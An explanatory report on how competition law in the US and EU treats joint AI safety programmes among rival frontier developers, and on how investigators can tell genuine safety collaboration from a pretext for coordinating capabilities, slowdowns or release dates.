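# Telling a genuine joint AI safety programme from a pretext for coordination among rival developers

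## Why enforcers permit joint research and when they suspect it

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits the agreements that rival companies may make. Its best-known target is the cartel, a group of competitors who agree to stop competing on price, output or customers. Rivals may still cooperate on many other things, including research. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, test each other's models, exchange information about threats and discuss safety methods. They do some of this through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

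Competition officials may want to know whether safety is the real purpose of a joint safety programme or a pretext. The main concern here is capability coordination, in which rivals jointly decide or align what their AI systems can do, how the firms train them, how fast the systems improve or when they reach the public.

### Cartels, joint ventures and the tests courts apply

Ordinary cartels often involve routine local business. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), which surveys enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, lists dozens of companies that Japan's competition authority sanctioned for rigging bids on condominium repairs. In a scheme of this kind, the contractors agree beforehand who will win a job and the others submit higher bids for show, so residents who collect several quotes wrongly believe they have compared competing offers.

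A joint research venture is an agreement between firms to do research together or pool their research, with or without forming a separate company. For example, two bakeries in the same town might split the cost of testing flours to find one that keeps bread fresh longer, while still competing to sell bread.

The main US statute is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which makes contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade illegal. Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade a little, so judges have had to decide which restraints are illegal. For a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, they apply the per se rule and condemn the agreement without examining its actual effects. If two bakers agree to charge at least $4 a loaf, a prosecutor has to prove that they agreed, and the bakers cannot defend themselves by arguing that $4 was a fair price.

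Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition. If the bakers shared a delivery van, a judge would ask how many other bakeries serve the town, whether deliveries became cheaper, and whether the bakers could have made the same savings with less cooperation.

The words "benefits to competition" matter for a safety programme because they may exclude safety gains. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would produce shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. One contributor to an expert panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the case probably prevents safety gains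 from offsetting lost competition. Developers can still argue that safer models sell better, or that shared tests let more firms enter the market, because those are claims about competition.

An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that is subordinate to a legitimate joint activity and reasonably necessary to it. Suppose two bakeries test flour together for a new recipe. Each might promise not to pass the unfinished recipe to a third bakery, because otherwise neither would share what it knows. A promise to close both shops on Sundays would not be ancillary, because the tests don't require it. Lawyers call a restriction that supports no joint activity a naked restraint.

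The same distinction applies to AI. Developers who find a weakness that all their models share might agree to keep it secret until everyone has fixed it, and that delay clearly serves the joint work. An agreement to hold back everyone's next model for six months would need a much fuller explanation.

European law has a similar structure. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined fourteen proposed forms of cooperation between AI companies under Article 101 of the EU treaty, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition but exempts some whose efficiencies outweigh the harm. The rules apply to foreign companies that do business in the EU, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Hua and Belfield think careful design can keep most of these strategies from causing serious legal problems, but they warn that legal uncertainty alone could deter companies from cooperating.

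### What joint research gains

The simplest argument for joint research is cost. The American Action Forum, a think tank, points out that collaboration allows research that one firm could not achieve alone. It also avoids duplication. If five developers each build the same test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, they pay five times for roughly one result.

A firm that makes a discovery rarely keeps all the value, because staff change jobs and rivals read its papers or copy its products. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, counts on this leakage in safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he describes a strategy in which other companies adopt safety techniques once one company has published them. Such adoption benefits the public, but the company that funds the work collects only part of the return and so has reason to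 do too little of it.

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that first choose how much research to do, which lowers their production costs, and then choose how much to produce. A fraction β of each firm's cost saving leaks to the other. An extra unit of research by one firm changes its rival's output in proportion to 2β − 1, so the rival produces more if β is above one half and less if it is below.

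When the spillover rate β is above one half, one firm's research helps the other on balance. A firm deciding alone ignores that benefit, so both firms do more research when they decide together. When β is below one half, research mainly takes business from the rival, and firms deciding together will agree to do less. With illustrative values (a demand slope of 1 and a research-cost parameter of 4), joint decisions raise research by about 61% when β is 0.8 and cut it by about 36% when β is 0.2.

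The model has only two firms and one kind of research, and it leaves out harm to anyone other than customers. It still gives a reason to treat different subjects differently within one AI programme. Safety findings that developers would publish anyway probably have a high β. Closely guarded training methods have a low β, which is where joint decisions are most likely to suppress effort.

### How the same meetings can help rivals collude

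A cartel is hard to run. Its members have to agree on terms, and because each then gains by cheating secretly, they also need a way to detect and punish cheating. A research venture can provide much of this by accident. It brings the right people together regularly and gives them a respectable reason to ask about each other's plans. If the venture produces something valuable, the members can threaten to shut out anyone who breaks the cartel's terms.

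Joint research also gives rivals a way to share competitively sensitive information, meaning non-public information that would let a rival predict or adjust to a firm's commercial decisions. For example, an engineer who tests a competitor's unreleased model for dangerous abilities learns roughly how good the model is and can guess when it will launch. The test may be impossible to run without that knowledge, so the exchange is weak evidence of a pretext by itself, and who receives the results afterwards matters more.

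In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group a total of €875 million over meetings with Daimler, which escaped a fine because it had reported the conduct. The companies had met for years to discuss a legitimate technical subject, how to clean diesel exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue. They also used the meetings to agree on the size of AdBlue tanks, which removed any doubt about whether one of them would clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to other parts of the cooperation, such as a standard filler neck. The same companies did genuine technical work and coordinated unlawfully in the same period, and an investigator of an AI programme should allow for that possibility too.

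### Holding back together and moving together

Capability coordination can take two forms, and they do different damage.

An agreement among rival developers to limit or delay improvements directly harms customers, who get a weaker model than competition would have given them, or wait longer for the same one. The effect is like that of a cartel cutting output to keep prices up. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to faster rivals, and an agreement removes that risk.

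A pending American lawsuit rests on this theory. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for developers in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. He argues that pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing commercial advantage, but concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably the same day.

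Six days later four paying subscribers sued the companies, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs say that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscriptions will be worth less as a result. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability," not to any company slowing on its own. These are allegations, and public statements of support for a proposal do not by themselves prove an agreement. The case is also not strictly one of pretext, since Amodei made his proposal openly, although an open agreement between competitors can be unlawful too.

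Moving together means sharing training methods so that rivalry between the members weakens. Suppose one developer finds a better approach to post-training, the stage after initial training on large data sets that shapes a model's behaviour and strengths. The developer would normally have a lead for some months, and it funded the research in the hope of gaining that lead. If a programme requires members to share such methods at once, none of them can gain a lead, so they have less reason to look for better methods.

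Customers may not notice this harm for a while. It is much harder to see than a delayed release because models may even improve as weaker members catch up. Over time, the members may explore one line of research instead of several, and a flaw in their shared method would then appear in all their models. Developers outside the group may fall behind because they lack access.

Sharing does not always harm customers, however. In the worked example above, raising β from 0.2 to 0.8 while each firm still sets its own research budget cuts each firm's research by a third, but its costs still fall by the same amount because it receives more from its rival. An enforcer who finds rivals sharing training methods therefore has to look at the effects, whereas a bare agreement to delay a product looks much closer to conduct that courts condemn outright.

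Developers can compete on safety, and both kinds of coordination can weaken that competition, even when a programme is wholly about safety. Hua and Belfield call responsible development an essential competitive parameter for AI companies. Amodei says that job candidates have chosen Anthropic because of particular safety practices, and that other companies became interested in those practices after candidates told them this. If the companies had agreed to adopt new practices only at the same time, they would not have faced that pressure.

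### Four signals to examine

Participants are unlikely to label a meeting as a pretext, so an investigator has to infer its purpose from several kinds of evidence.

Internal documents can show what employees thought the programme was for, especially when they wrote without an outside audience in mind. The list of participating staff matters because a safety researcher and a head of product can do different things with the same information. Another signal is scope drift, the spread of a programme's activities beyond the purpose its members declared at the start. The last signal is a change in release dates or training decisions soon after the members meet.

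Dates are most useful for detecting companies that hold back together, since a delay changes the launch date. Companies that move together may not change any launch dates, so the agenda and attendance list are likely to reveal more in those cases. Each of these signals also has innocent explanations. Safety research does lead into training methods, and a company that learns of a dangerous flaw at a meeting ought to delay its release.

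### Where US guidance stands

In April 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which share responsibility for civil enforcement of US competition law, published joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines covered joint ventures, research agreements and information exchanges, and described "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally bring a case, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). The zone for research applied where at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. A programme that included most of the frontier developers might not have qualified, because so few comparable efforts would remain outside it.

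The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the agencies said the guidelines did not reflect later court decisions and relied on outdated material. Another firm, Winston & Strawn, notes that the agencies offered no replacement and pointed businesses to the statutes and case law.

On February 23, 2026, under new leadership, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into what new guidance should contain, with comments due by April 24. The FTC said in its announcement that many collaborations help consumers by lowering costs and enabling investment in innovation, while some put competition at risk. Its examples of subjects that might need guidance included data sharing, joint licensing and algorithmic pricing, but not AI safety.

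The work was still under way on July 1, when experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked for the safety zones to be restored and for clearer rules on exchanging information. By the autumn AI companies were going much further and seeking a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration described that request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had already questioned the companies' sincerity in September, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But that same month a senior US official said in Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

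Neither agency appears to have issued new guidelines by early December 2026. On November 17, most experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel opposed an exemption for AI safety but saw value in guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. For now, developers and investigators have to rely on court decisions and statutes such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason.

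## Deciding what proof of pretext would establish

Neither American nor European competition law makes pretext an offence. Four developers could advertise joint safety tests that they run mainly to improve their reputations without breaking any competition rule, although the advertising might mislead the public. Investigators look for pretext because it can help them answer the questions that decide cases.

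Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in *Board of Trade of Chicago v. United States* (1918) that a good intention does not save a harmful restriction, but that knowing what the parties intended may help a court "to interpret facts and to predict consequences." Evidence of purpose therefore matters most when the other facts are unclear. An investigator who has only a list of meetings and a list of late launches may need it badly, whereas it adds little to a signed agreement to delay every member's next model.

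### Where evidence of purpose helps

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements, not decisions a company makes by itself, so a case begins with whether the rivals agreed to anything. The members of a joint safety programme plainly have, but while their charter may prove that they agreed to test each other's models, it does not prove that they agreed to delay launching them. If their notes show that they spent the test sessions comparing launch plans, an investigator has reason to suspect that the false description of the sessions hides a second, unwritten agreement. The false description does not prove one, because people also hide things out of embarrassment or fear of leaks.

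If the rivals did agree on a restriction, a court must choose between the per se rule and the rule of reason, and genuine joint work can affect which it applies. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), thousands of composers sold one licence covering all their songs at one price, which was literally price fixing. The Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule, largely because no composer could have offered such a licence alone. Developers might argue similarly that no single company can test several rivals' unreleased models. Proof that the tests were a pretext would defeat that argument, and the court would be left with an ordinary agreement between competitors about when to sell.

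An open agreement can fall under the per se rule even if it is not a pretext. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small. A formal agreement to pause might count as a naked limit on output and so be illegal per se. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Felstead notes that a pause needs firm commitments and compliance checks to work, but a plaintiff would use these same features to prove the agreement.

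Purpose also bears on whether a restriction was ancillary to real research. The test goes back to *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co.* (1898), in which Judge William Howard Taft distinguished restrictions that serve a lawful main contract from those whose only purpose is to restrain competition. Modern courts expect the restriction to be reasonably necessary, but they don't usually require it to be the only method that could have worked.

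Suppose four developers agree to hold back their new models for six months while a joint team tests them. An investigator would ask why the delay covers all the models and why it lasts six months. The delay may be ancillary if the staff chose six months because the tests take that long, but not if they chose it because the slowest member's model would be ready by then, however good the tests are. A court should therefore decide whether each restriction is ancillary, rather than judge the programme as a whole.

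The companies generally have to supply the evidence on this point. In *Deslandes v. McDonald's* (2023), workers challenged a clause that stopped one McDonald's restaurant from hiring another's staff. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that the claim that a restriction is ancillary is a defence, so the workers did not have to disprove it in their complaint. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* quotes a related proposal for new agency guidelines from Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC. Under his proposal, a collaboration would lose any safe harbour if it imposed restraints unrelated to its legitimate objectives, or if its members exchanged sensitive information that the work did not need.

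The remaining use of purpose evidence is to test whether a claimed benefit is credible. Under the rule of reason, as the Supreme Court set it out in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the plaintiff first has to show that the restraint substantially harmed competition. The defendants then offer a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can reply that the defendants could have achieved it with a less harmful restraint. Pretext matters mostly when the defendants offer their benefit. When Kodak was sued for refusing to sell spare parts to independent repair firms, it said it was protecting its patents. Its parts manager testified that patents had not crossed his mind when the policy began, and a federal appeals court in 1997 let the jury's verdict against Kodak stand on that issue. Kodak was accused of monopolisation, not of agreeing with rivals, but the same reasoning applies to agreements.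 If nobody at a developer mentioned safety until its lawyers prepared a defence, a court may give the safety justification little weight.

A plaintiff who disproves the justification must still prove that the programme harmed competition. Under the rule of reason, a joint programme that did not harm competition is lawful even if every public statement about it was false.

### Sincere motives under *Professional Engineers*

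The hardest American precedent for a safety programme to overcome is the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, in which the society defended its ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure.

The trial judge rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that he did not have to. In the Court's view, Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act. The Court also held that the engineers' frequent work on projects that affect public safety did not justify an exception.

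The judges therefore did not need to ask whether the engineers were sincere. By the same reasoning, four AI developers could honestly fear their next models, agree for that reason alone to release nothing before the spring, and still lose in court. Internal documents proving their sincerity would not help them much. An investigator who finds that a programme is genuine has ruled out pretext but has not shown that the programme's restrictions are lawful.

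It is unclear how far the precedent reaches. The case concerned a ban on price competition, and the Court accepted that some ethical rules can promote competition. Justice Harry Blackmun, who agreed with the result, worried that the majority had left professions too little "elbowroom" for such rules. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who were never customers. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years in litigation to find out, since a successful private plaintiff recovers three times its losses.

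Later decisions give the developers little reason for confidence. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants stopped taking new cases until the government paid them more. The Supreme Court accepted that better pay might improve representation but still condemned the boycott. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), college sports authorities asked for special treatment because of their educational mission, and the Court replied that it had regularly refused such requests. A lower court that excused an agreed AI pause simply because the danger was great would depart significantly from these cases.

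The developers' better reply is that safety work improves the product. Customers don't want a model that deletes their files or follows instructions a criminal has hidden in a web page. If joint testing makes models less likely to do these things, it produces a benefit that competition law already recognises, so the court doesn't have to weigh competition against some other public good.

*United States v. Brown University* (1993) supports this reply. A group of leading universities had agreed to offer financial aid only according to need and to compare the awards they offered to students they had admitted in common. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the only one to go to trial, argued that the agreement let poorer students attend and gave everyone a more varied and therefore better education. A federal appeals court held that the trial judge should have considered these claims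 properly under the rule of reason, since competition is supposed to deliver better quality and wider choice. The case settled before another trial, so MIT never had to prove that the benefits were real.

The reply works better for some activities than for others. "We tested together and found flaws that none of us would have found alone" describes an improvement that comes from cooperation. "Without the agreement we would all have released too early" is close to what the engineers argued, because it treats competition as the cause of the danger. A third argument falls between these two. Customers often can't tell which models are safe, so a common standard could strengthen competition on safety by helping them choose. But a published test score or label would give customers the same information, so this argument would rarely justify an agreement to withhold a model that fails.

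A further difficulty is that some safety work mainly benefits people who aren't customers. A business that buys access to a model gains if the model stops leaking the business's data, but if the model stops helping strangers to make a pathogen, most of the gain goes to the public. Joint work is probably most valuable when it deals with catastrophic risk, but the more a programme focuses on that risk, the harder it is to describe its benefits as improvements for paying customers.

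### The proof an American case needs at each stage

A private plaintiff's complaint must first survive a motion to dismiss. The U.S. Supreme Court set the standard in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), where telephone and internet subscribers accused four regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories and to obstruct new competitors. The subscribers pointed to the companies' similar behaviour and to one chief executive's remark that competing in another company's territory might earn a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right."

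The Court ordered the case dismissed because each company had its own reasons to act as it did, and similar behaviour is as consistent with independent decisions as with a conspiracy. The judge assumes that the facts in a complaint are true and decides whether they are enough to suggest that the companies agreed, not whether the plaintiff will probably win. Courts screen cases this early partly because discovery, in which the parties must hand over documents, can account for as much as 90% of litigation costs when it is actively used.

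Both sides in *Twombly* accepted that an agreement could be inferred if several competitors made complex and unprecedented changes to their pricing at the very same time for no other visible reason. An AI equivalent might be four developers all adding the same unusual waiting period to their release schedules in one week. It would not be enough for each of them to release a model a month late, because software delays are common. Lawyers call evidence a plus factor if it points to an agreement when similar behaviour alone does not. The subscribers' lawsuit over an alleged slowdown, which Huamani reported, will have to satisfy *Twombly* if the companies ask the court to dismiss it.

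The Justice Department and the FTC can demand documents and look for evidence of pretext before they sue, when a private plaintiff may have only press reports.

After discovery, defendants usually ask for summary judgment, a ruling that the evidence is too weak for a trial. To avoid that ruling, the plaintiff needs evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently. The U.S. Supreme Court set out this requirement in *Monsanto Co. v. Spray-Rite Service Corp.* (1984). Monsanto had dropped Spray-Rite, a discount herbicide wholesaler, after other distributors complained about its prices. The Court held that complaints followed by a termination do not prove a conspiracy, because manufacturers routinely hear complaints and may drop a distributor for their own reasons. Spray-Rite needed evidence of "a conscious commitment to a common scheme."

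Spray-Rite still won because it had evidence that Monsanto had pressed other discounters to raise their prices and had threatened their supplies, and the Court thought a jury could infer an agreement from that. In an AI programme, a message asking a rival to confirm that it will also delay its launch resembles this additional evidence, whereas a safety meeting followed by a delayed launch resembles only the complaint followed by the termination.

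*Matsushita Electric Industrial Co. v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (1986) applied the standard to competitors. American television makers said that Japanese companies had conspired for about two decades to drive them out of business by selling at a loss in the United States. The Supreme Court found the theory hard to believe, since the supposed conspirators would have lost money for years with little hope of recovering it. It held that a plaintiff with an economically implausible theory needs more persuasive evidence than usual.

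This part of *Matsushita* applies differently to the two forms of capability coordination. A joint slowdown makes obvious economic sense for the developers, but it is harder to see why a leading developer would give its best training methods to weaker rivals. An investigator who suspects such sharing should look for what the leader received in return, such as computing power, payment or a promise about some other product.

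A civil plaintiff has to prove at trial that an agreement more likely than not existed, while a criminal prosecutor has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Evidence of pretext can help at every stage, but its value depends on the real reason that the false explanation hid. Suppose a developer tells the public that it delayed a model for safety tests, but its staff blame a chip shortage in internal messages. Those messages suggest that the developer decided independently, which weakens the case for an agreement. If the staff had instead written that the company was waiting for a rival, the same false explanation would be strong evidence against the company.

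### Disguised cartels in European law

An agreement can breach Article 101 of the EU treaty through its object or its effects. It is a restriction by object if it is harmful enough by its nature that the European Commission does not have to prove its effects. To decide this, the Commission examines the agreement's terms, aims and economic setting. It may consider the parties' intentions but does not have to prove them.

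The Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, which explain how it assesses cooperation between competitors, apply this idea to research. They treat most research agreements as harmless or beneficial. But an agreement restricts competition by object if it does not really concern joint research and serves to disguise a cartel, for instance one that fixes prices, limits output or shares out markets. The Commission then does not have to measure the agreement's effects, so proof of pretext comes closer to having a legal effect of its own than it does anywhere in American law.

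A joint programme can still break competition law even if its research is genuine. In the AdBlue case, the Commission found a restriction by object although the car makers had done real technical work together. The case is a close precedent for AI developers because the companies restricted technical development without fixing prices.

The EU's nearest equivalent to *Professional Engineers* is the *Irish Beef* judgment of 2008. Ireland's main beef processors had too many plants and planned to cut the industry's capacity by about a quarter. The companies that stayed would pay others to leave. The government had helped commission a study that recommended a reduction. The EU's Court of Justice held that an agreement can restrict competition by object even if the parties had no wish to harm competition and were pursuing other legitimate aims. Developers who agreed, with a government's encouragement,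 to train fewer models would be in a similar position.

Good aims can count later in a European case. Under Article 101(3), companies can defend an agreement by proving that it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The courts have also excused some professional and sporting rules that pursue a legitimate public interest, but in December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that this exception does not cover restrictions by object. A sincere safety aim might therefore excuse a rule that happens to reduce competition, such as a reasonable testing requirement, but an agreed limit on output would have to meet all the conditions of Article 101(3).

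Joint research between competitors also has a safe harbour in the EU if their combined market share is no more than 25%. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* recommends the same threshold for the United States. A programme that included most of the leading developers would probably exceed that threshold and so not qualify. The center would also exclude per se illegal agreements from any safe harbour, so a joint delay might be unprotected whatever the members' market share.

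### How the 2026 bill would make purpose decisive

Under the law described so far, purpose is a piece of evidence, but a statute that exempted safety work would require companies to prove it. U.S. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed such a statute on July 23, 2026, when they introduced S. 5105, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. The bill's text covers much more, including AI that could substantially help someone develop a biological or cyber weapon, AI that people can no longer properly oversee or shut down, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the other listed dangers. It would not cover many everyday safety problems, such as a chatbot that gives a teenager harmful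 advice.

The bill would protect exchanges of information and assistance between companies about a listed risk. It would also protect agreements between them to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce a listed risk, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. The bill does not require the department to approve the plan or the companies to wait for a reply.

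A company that claimed the exemption would have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing the risk, although the definition of that phrase allows other purposes for an "insubstantial part" of the action. A company that received information would also need internal controls to limit the use of that information for any purpose other than addressing the risk.

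The bill would change the outcome for the four frightened developers who agree to release nothing before the spring. Under *Professional Engineers* they would probably lose, however sincere they were. Under the bill they could win by proving their sincerity, without having to show any benefit to competition, if the danger was on the list and they had sent the notice. An investigator would have a strong reason to look for a second purpose, because finding a substantial one would remove the exemption. That would not prove a violation, because the case would return to ordinary competition law, where the companies could still argue that the restriction was ancillary or did no harm.

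The bill's definition of exclusive purpose does not explain whether a benefit that the companies foresaw and welcomed counts as one of their purposes. If developers delay a model by two months for tests and by a third month so that one member can catch up, the third month clearly has a different purpose. But almost every joint delay also helps its members commercially, because it protects them from faster rivals. If that benefit counts as a purpose, the exemption might protect hardly any delays. If it doesn't, companies could protect a delay that they wanted mainly for commercial reasons, as long as their documents mentioned only the risk.

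The bill's text also differs in places from the sponsors' summary. The summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists price fixing, market allocation and boycotts as conduct that stays illegal, and says companies must notify the Justice Department before any coordinated action. In the bill, the clause that preserves those prohibitions refers only to the exchange of information and assistance, and the duty to notify applies only to delays and limits. The first difference could matter for an agreement about which customers each developer may serve with a risky model, because such an agreement might both reduce a real danger and divide the market. It may not matter for price fixing, which would be very hard to present as a safety measure.

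Even under the bill, the Attorney General could seek an injunction against a well-meant restriction if it was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. The companies' notices to the department would stay secret, so a customer who suspected a pretext could not obtain them through a freedom of information request.

### Exemption, ordinary law or agency guidance

*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Just Security, August 2026) makes the fullest case for the bill. Its authors have a stake in the bill because they work through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors and supports it. The article argues that company lawyers can't approve quick contact between researchers at rival firms while the law remains uncertain. One example it gives is distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. The director of the Frontier Model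 Forum testified that its members had cautiously discussed how to detect distillation by foreign companies but, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it.

They also explain that guidance from the agencies would not be enough, because it would not bind private plaintiffs or stop claims under state law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that competition law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, but companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed a statutory exemption the next year. That history is a good argument for the half of the bill that deals with information. It gives less support to the half on joint delays, because the 2015 law protected exchanges of information and assistance and did not let competitors agree to hold back their products.

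An antitrust exemption has supporters in both parties. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow version in the annual defence policy bill. The sponsors of S. 5105 list Google and the advocacy group Encode AI among its supporters.

Opponents doubt that companies would keep to the purpose an exemption requires. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the large developers' request a ruse, and the Trump administration and the FTC's chair have also questioned the companies' motives. On the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel, one expert said industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another said the developers' own incentives had already failed to protect the public and preferred regulation before a model's release.

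These criticisms are strongest against the broad exemption companies sought in the autumn. S. 5105 is narrower and puts the burden of proof on the companies, but it would still allow a joint slowdown if they could prove the right purpose. Some opponents think companies don't need any new protection. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several legal routes already allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

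A middle group, including most of the Chamber's panel, would keep the law as it is and have the agencies explain how they apply it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants new guidelines to include a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security. Felstead would like the guidelines to describe when a pause would fall under the rule of reason, although he thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger levels. Companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring, so no court would have to examine their motives.

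Guidance could make information sharing much easier, because companies would know which exchanges the agencies regard as normal. It could do less for an agreed pause, because the agencies can decline to bring a case but cannot overrule *Professional Engineers* or stop a subscriber from suing.

A business review letter has the same limits, and an article in Just Security objects that one can take months to arrive. But a letter also helps an investigator, because to get one the companies have to tell the Justice Department in advance what they plan to do and who will take part. If they later do something else, the investigator can compare their conduct with their own dated description.

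## Measuring a programme against its declared scope

A programme's declared scope is the purpose, subjects, members and limits that the companies wrote down when the programme began or when they formally amended it. Few joint programmes have a business review letter, so an investigator usually has to piece together the declared scope from documents the companies wrote for different readers. To measure scope drift, the investigator needs a baseline that is specific and older than the conduct in question.

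### Fixing the baseline

The charter is the best place to start because every member approved it. Contracts between the members often add practical limits, such as who may see a test result and how soon they must delete it. Budgets are a useful check on both. If the charter covers only joint testing but the members set aside a third of their first-year budget for market research, they planned work that the charter left out.

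Public announcements are less reliable, because press officers write them to attract attention and a phrase such as "working together for safer AI" could cover almost anything. They do establish a date, though, and show what the companies wanted customers and officials to believe. Filings with a government deserve more weight, because a company can lose legal protection if its filing is incomplete.

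The investigator should note the date, author and intended reader of each document, and exclude from the baseline anything written after the disputed activity began. A charter that the members rewrote in June is poor evidence of what they had agreed in February. If the earlier documents conflict, a text that all the members signed should count for more than one company's press release.

The finished baseline should fit on a page. For an imaginary programme, it might read: "Four developers will test whether their models obey instructions that criminals have hidden in web pages. They will test only models already on sale. Security researchers will do the work. Nobody will discuss launch dates." An outsider could use that description to tell which items on an agenda are in scope.

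Many charters are much vaguer. If the members' stated purpose is "to advance the safe development of AI", no agenda item is clearly outside it. The investigator can then build a working baseline from the first work plan, the first budget and the agendas of the opening months. It also helps to ask each company separately which subjects it thought the programme covered, before anyone there has seen the list of disputed items. If three companies say that release plans were off limits and the fourth says they were always part of the work, the members probably never agreed on whether the programme covered them.

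A programme can be a pretext from the start. If the disputed subject was on the agenda from the first meeting, the investigator has no drift to measure and has to judge the activity directly.

A vague charter is weak evidence of bad faith, because lawyers often describe a purpose broadly to avoid amending it later. But vagueness doesn't help the companies much either, because to defend a restriction as ancillary they have to connect it to a particular joint activity, and "safety" is too general for that. In PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays*, Rishi Satia, a partner at the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises companies to define a collaboration's purpose clearly at the start, tie each restraint to that purpose and review the restraints regularly.

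### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

American law gives companies a financial reason to write down what they plan to do. The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* began as a 1984 law on joint research. Congress extended it to joint production in 1993 and, in 2004, to organisations that set technical standards.

The Act covers a "joint venture", which it defines broadly as a group of activities that two or more parties carry out for purposes ranging from theoretical analysis, through basic engineering techniques and prototype testing, to making a product. Collecting and exchanging research information also counts. The parties don't have to form a company. Four developers who test each other's models would probably qualify.

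A court must judge a venture that fits the definition under the rule of reason, considering its effects on competition in research and development as well as in finished products. The companies don't have to notify the government to receive this protection.

Members of a joint venture have to file a notification if they want to limit the damages they might owe. Within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a member may send the Attorney General and the FTC a notice naming the parties and describing the venture's "nature and objectives". One of the agencies then has 30 days to publish a general description in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal. The rest stays confidential, so customers can read only that description, but government investigators can read the whole filing.

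Under the Justice Department's staff manual, in a chapter also called *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, companies decide how much detail to give, but their protection depends on an adequate description. Staff check each filing for anything that might justify a preliminary inquiry, but they publish the notice whether or not they open one, so publication does not imply approval.

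A plaintiff who sues after the notification takes effect, over conduct within its scope, can recover only actual damages, interest and legal costs instead of the usual triple damages. The limit also applies to similar claims under state law. It doesn't stop the government from seeking an injunction.

Congress excluded several activities from the definition of a joint venture, and these exclusions matter most for capability coordination. As part of a protected venture, competitors may exchange information about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing, distribution or how they make their own products only if the venture's purpose reasonably requires it. The Act never covers agreements to divide a market.

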